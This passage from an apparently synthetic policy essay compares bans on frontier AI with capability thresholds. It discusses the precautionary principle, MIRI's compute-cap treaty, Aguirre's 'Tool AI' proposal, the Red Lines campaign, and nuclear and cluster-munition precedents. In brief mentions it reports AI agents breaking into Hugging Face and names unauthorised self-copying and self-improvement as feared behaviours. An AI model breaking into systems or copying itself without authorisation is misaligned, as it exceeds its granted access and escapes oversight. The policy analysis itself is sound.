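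Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. People could identify someone killed in an AI-assisted attack, but not a patient who died because a ban delayed a drug. The decision model at least counts both deaths. Sunstein accepts, though, that the principle might push governments to deal with problems they have neglected.

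A narrower version avoids some of this difficulty. The maximin rule tells regulators to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach, because it poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are hard to quantify. Sunstein's 2024 article traces the philosophical case to John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold together:

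- The chooser can't assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about what could be gained beyond the safe option.
- The other options include outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Few people who didn't know the probabilities would risk being shot for an extra $50.

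The first and third conditions plausibly hold for the most dangerous AI systems. Bostrom's argument bears on the second, since people who hope that superintelligence will cure fatal diseases care a great deal about the possible gain. Sunstein similarly warns that maximin can eliminate potential "miracles". The second condition is easier to meet for a narrow ban, because people would give up little if systems outside the banned class could do most of the same useful work. Maximin is therefore a better argument for banning a few especially risky designs than for banning all frontier models.

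Lawyers also disagree about how much the precautionary principle can require. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, because the scientific debate over extinction from AI is unsettled, the principle could in theory require governments to regulate the threat. It distinguishes this from the weaker claim that the principle justifies regulation if a government chooses it. Even a duty to regulate wouldn't settle whether to use a ban or a ceiling.

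### Mistakes that can't be undone

A government can lift a mistaken ban, but it can't recall published weights or undo deaths from a pandemic. The simple model reflects this difference only indirectly, through the size of *H*. If a company hosts its model and can withdraw it after a tenth of the harm has occurred, *H* falls from 1,000*B* to 100*B*, and the required sensitivity falls from 98.3% to 82.9%. A ceiling is therefore easier to justify for a hosted model than for one whose weights anyone can download, provided someone notices the harm in time.

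Waiting has extra value when a decision is irreversible and more information is on the way. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying a technology further, from learning by waiting, which comes with time alone. Learning by doing can commit society to something dangerous, but waiting to learn more delays the benefits.

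Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their mathematical model, a company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it tends to go too fast. If such a company still chooses to go slower than the cap, the information it is waiting for must be valuable enough that society gains from the delay too. The regulator therefore needs only the cap, with no taxes or subsidies below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across the ways companies might learn and the attitudes to risk they might have, but they leave open where to set the limit and how to enforce it.

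They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers learned a lot by continuing. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The lack of significant harm up to then is also weak evidence against a small risk of disaster. If the chance of disaster had been 5%, there would still have been a 95% chance of avoiding it.

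Whether to wait for evidence before regulating depends on how fast the evidence comes. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines this problem in climate policy. If scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, a government may do better to wait before cutting emissions. If scientists learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point, the government should act early. AI looks more like the second case, because capabilities are growing quickly and testing is lagging behind.

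### Fixing the rule in advance or deciding later

Legislators must also decide how much of a ban or a ceiling to spell out in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines a rule as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content is settled afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Usually, rules cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply.

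Capability thresholds and bans on model classes can each be written as rules or standards. A maximum score on a named test is a rule, as is a ban on a listed training method. A ceiling on "dangerous" cyber capability is a standard, and a ban on superintelligence that leaves courts to work out the meaning is largely one too. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from how detailed a law is, since legislators can write a simple rule or a very complicated one.

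Writing a rule is worth the effort when many people will use it. Millions of drivers follow the same speed limit, but only a handful of models are at the frontier at any time, and a test may be out of date within a year. Judging each model separately might therefore take officials less effort than perfecting a test in advance. But Kaplow finds that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily work out what it requires. And if a court applies a standard only after a catastrophe, it is too late to prevent the harm. Officials could instead apply a standard before release, though a developer might then spend billions on a model without knowing whether they would approve it.

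How well people understand the danger matters too. The National Academies report that Coglianese helped write gives an example from pipeline regulation. US and Canadian regulators order companies to protect steel from corrosion with a low electric current, because the cause is well understood and the remedy works almost everywhere. Damage from digging varies much more from place to place, so US regulators also require each company to write its own prevention plan. The report adds that regulators may need to change their mix of rules as an industry's technology changes. No known remedy for dangerous AI is as dependable as the electric current, so legislators who set detailed rules now should expect to revise them.

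### Expiry dates and updating

A temporary ban loses less of a safe model's benefits than a permanent one, which considerably changes the decision model's result. Suppose a safe model's benefits would arrive evenly over eight years, and a ban lasts two years, after which officials can reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones. Wrongly banning a safe model then loses a quarter of *B*. If releasing a dangerous model would still do its full harm, and that harm is 100*B*, the temporary ban is the better choice unless the test catches more than 95.7% of dangerous models, compared with 82.9% for a permanent ban. If the harm is 20*B*, the figure rises from 14.5% to 78.6%.

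That calculation assumes that two years are enough to learn how to tell the models apart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. It models a company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a limit and, to keep its lead over a rival, must reach every stage of development no more than 12 months late.

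In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so the danger would have to be halved almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development would take at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. But if research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, and the company would have to exceed either the limit on danger or the limit on delay. A ban that ends on a fixed date carries the same risk, because it ends whether or not the research has succeeded.

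Under Gan's main policy, the company does safety research first, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. Because its supply of computing power keeps growing, starting a year late lets it follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In one version, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. They still show that customers can lose little from a delay if researchers use the time well. A ban that also stopped safety research would cause much of the same loss while providing little of the safety benefit.

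If a ban expires on a set date unless legislators renew it, companies can end the ban by stalling the vote, but a mistaken ban that stays in force until legislators repeal it can outlast the reasons for it. In the EU, looser rules for the simplest gene-edited crops will take effect about ten years after the 2018 court ruling on them. An AI ban meant to last two years would forfeit all of *B* if it took that long to lift.

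## Proposals that combine a ban with thresholds

A ban can stay in place until a specified condition is met, rather than expire on a fixed date. Most serious proposals to ban superintelligence or closely related systems work this way. They forbid a class of systems and set a measurable threshold well short of it, so that officials know when to act. ControlAI's draft UK bill uses precursors to set this threshold, and three other proposals set one with varying precision.

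*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025) would forbid one combination of properties. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two policy organisations, asks governments to agree on prohibitions and leaves them to choose which.

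| | MIRI's draft treaty | *Keep the Future Human* | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy | Uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit in any circumstances |
| Measurable line | 10²⁴ operations for training | 10²⁷ operations for training, 10²⁰ a second in use | None yet |
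| What would lift the ban | A record of solved alignment problems, expert consensus, and controls on misuse | A guarantee that such systems are secure | No condition stated |

### A treaty built on a compute cap

No inspector could safely test whether a system is able to destroy humanity. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring governments to presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only that a training run was too large.

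Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show officials its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

The cap is strict enough that, by mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. The treaty's technical body can still order a pause if monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying abilities.

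The rules on chips support the cap. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Like any fixed compute limit, the cap would weaken as training methods improved. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run below 10²² operations could, in just over four years, match one that takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

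This restriction on research is probably the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The draft would forbid people to do, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues argue that without this rule, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. They also think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, so a narrow rule might be enough.

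The reply is convincing for a ban that has to last decades. A two-year ban could more easily omit the research rule, because negotiators could offset a ninefold improvement by lowering the cap. The rule would also be hard to keep narrow, because an engineer who halves the cost of training a medical model may have found a method that works just as well for general-purpose models.

Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the ban and say it might last decades. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and experts agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development. The United States and China would both have to approve any lasting change to the limits, so either could keep the ban in force even after the other had decided it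 was safe to lift it.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. But they admitted in 2025 that the political will for it was missing, and repeated this when they published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026.

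### Forbidding a combination

Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk. He would allow systems that have only one or two of his three properties. He calls these systems "Tool AI". For example, a self-driving car acts autonomously but can only drive, and a chatbot may be intelligent and general but wait for instructions. The proposal's website, Keep The Future Human, says that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three properties until developers can guarantee that such systems are secure.

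The essay's caps apply to both training and use. The limit on use, 10²⁰ operations a second, is roughly what 100,000 H100s can perform. Below the caps, the safety requirements become stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combine all three strictly liable for harm, which would give them a financial reason to avoid the banned class even where officials are slow to act.

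Keep The Future Human argues that this would not wreck the AI industry, because Tool AI would still be an enormous business. Smaller models would need huge numbers of chips, and companies would invest in making models better and more specialised instead of bigger.

That is plausible for chipmakers but less so for companies that sell agents, because customers pay for the combination that Aguirre wants to forbid. GPT-6 Astra can already work for more than a day on a hard programming problem, which suggests it has a fair amount of all three properties. A developer can also turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and letting it run repeatedly, so a permitted system may need only small changes to become a forbidden one.

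Aguirre's compute cap wouldn't help much with today's models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is half of Aguirre's limit and about 500 times MIRI's. MIRI's cap would exclude nearly everything dangerous, so the definition of superintelligence in its treaty would seldom matter. Under Aguirre's proposal, officials would have to judge how intelligent, general and autonomous a system is, and none of those properties has an agreed unit of measurement.

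### Red lines that governments have yet to draw

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced the third proposal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The proposal asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

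The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them. Some concern uses, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern what a system can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation. A few include a rudimentary capability threshold. One would ban manipulating large populations with AI that is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts. To apply that rule, officials would need a test of persuasiveness and an agreed group of experts for comparison.

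The campaign gives no condition for lifting a ban, but several of its examples include an exception. A rule against the "uncontrolled release" of powerful hacking agents allows controlled release, so a developer with good safeguards might comply without changing its model. Governments would have to decide how good the safeguards must be, and most of the dispute about Astra was over that question.

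OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards, and the campaign treats this promise as an example of a red line already in operation. OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical. Z.ai, which signed the call, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can turn software fixes into exploits. No binding red line exists, so neither company broke one. But these cases suggest that the call attracted such broad support partly because it postponed the difficult choices.

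Sceptics doubt that rival governments will ever agree. The campaign replies that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. The chemical weapons example is stronger, because the 1972 treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme after joining it.

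### Testing up to 150 kilotons, or not at all

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for their numerical cap. The treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size.

To check the 1974 treaty, seismologists had to detect a tremor, identify it as a nuclear explosion, and estimate its size. At 150 kilotons the first two steps are easy, but the third was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from Columbia University. Checking a total ban doesn't require the third step, because any nuclear explosion violates the ban.

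The estimates depended on a formula from past tests. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give its general form as

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *M* is the measured magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants. The correction accounts for the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion there produces a smaller signal than an equal one at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. The same proportional error would make a legal 40-kiloton explosion appear to be at the limit.

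Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that such errors had led to false claims of Soviet cheating. Van der Vink and Paine report that even after the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than the expected random error. The two countries exchanged the data needed to settle such disputes only in 1988. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States didn't ratify the treaty until 1990, after joint experiments on measuring explosions.

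The total ban was therefore easier to verify for large explosions but harder for very small ones. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that every monitoring network is unreliable below some explosion size, especially if someone tries to hide a test. An earlier paper, *Seismic methods for verifying nuclear test bans*, put that limit at about one kiloton.

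Whether undetected nuclear tests matter depends on what the cheater could learn from them. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports an earlier finding that small hidden tests wouldn't let countries with little testing experience master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing.

A capability ceiling for AI has a more severe version of the 1974 treaty's difficulty. Everyone might agree that a model is good at cyberattacks but disagree about whether it exceeds the ceiling, and better elicitation can change a model's score far more than Nevada's geology changed estimates of a test's yield. MIRI's rule on chips works more like a total ban, because an inspector who found 40 linked H100s in an undeclared warehouse could identify a violation without knowing what they had computed.

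The comparison with nuclear tests fails in two ways. A large explosion sends out a signal that other countries can detect, while a training run doesn't. As methods improve, a small training run can also produce a more capable model each year without getting any larger, whereas the force of a one-kiloton test doesn't change. The violations an AI treaty was least able to detect would therefore become more dangerous over time.

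Negotiators may also choose a numerical limit because it restricts little. The US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon first proposed 100, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think that negotiators probably chose the final figure largely because it barely affected the American weapons programme. The limit also took effect almost two years after the treaty was signed, and until then both sides were free to test much larger bombs. A long delay before an AI treaty took effect would similarly give companies a reason to start their biggest training runs early.

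Doubts about verification can also hide other objections. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to keep testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in October 1999, so a rule that is easier to check doesn't necessarily win more support.

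### A banned weapon with legal versions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive bomblets. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. But the convention exempts a weapon if it has all five of these features:

- It contains fewer than ten bomblets.
- Each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms.
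- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, is one of the weapons that qualify. It releases two bomblets that each search for an armoured vehicle.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons based on features that an inspector can find by taking the weapon apart. Some governments wanted to exempt any weapon with a low enough failure rate, but the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, had failed about 1% of the time in tests and closer to 10% of the time in Lebanon in 2006.

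An AI ban could use a similar list of features. A law against long-term planning agents might exempt a system if its developer rewarded it only for results within one session, gave it a fixed set of tools, and kept the weights on its own servers. Inspectors could check these features from training records and permissions. The developer would have to show that every feature was present, so it could not avoid the ban by removing features, as gun makers could under the old US assault-weapons law.

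The exemption for cluster munitions makes sense because the features it requires address known causes of harm. A child can't pick up a bomblet that has destroyed itself. Nobody can say with similar confidence that a short session or a fixed set of tools makes an advanced AI system safe, because the system might have learned goals that its developer never rewarded. Software features are also easier to remove than a fuse, at least for someone who has a copy of the weights.

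A list of exemptions would better suit specialised systems, such as a weather model trained only on weather data. MIRI's treaty allows exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but it leaves the decision to the technical body's director, whom the United States or China could overrule. Published criteria would let developers know in advance what they could build.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but the treaty can still save lives because every army that gives up these weapons leaves fewer of them on the ground. A ban on superintelligence would achieve much less with partial membership if, as its supporters believe, one system built anywhere could threaten everyone.

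### Who wants what

Supporters of prohibition include Sanders, ControlAI and the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote, calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Their best argument is that humanity may not get a second chance, so the law has to stop development before there is a system to test.

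These supporters disagree about how long a ban should last. The statement's ban could end, while Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026 would forbid superintelligence permanently. The statement doesn't define a broad consensus, so it is unclear whether a few respected dissenters could prolong the ban.

Those who prefer thresholds and testing, including the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, argue that regulators should act on evidence about a particular model. OpenAI's handling of Astra is their best example, because most users lost access only to its strongest hacking abilities. Their argument is strong as long as testers can find a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards can contain them.

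Some companies in this camp now want more than voluntary tests. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' "OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules" (September 2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026). Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

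The best argument for rules on companies, which Ball and Ramakrishnan supported in 2025, is still that some dangers come from how a company behaves, whatever its models can do. OpenAI's slow discovery of the attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with a similar focus, though nobody can enforce it in court. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (September 2026).

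The US administration opposes binding limits. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" ("Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue", CBS News, September 2026). A few days later, on the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle" AI ("Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution", Associated Press, September 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has also implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down together, although Meta delayed one of its own models over safety concerns ("Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns", ETV Bharat, September 2026).

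The best argument against binding limits is that a country that accepts them alone gives up the benefits and may still face the danger, because its rivals continue. Scher and colleagues agree with much of this. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, and conclude that the limits have to bind both countries. The administration has so far agreed with China only to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking, according to Axios' "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026).
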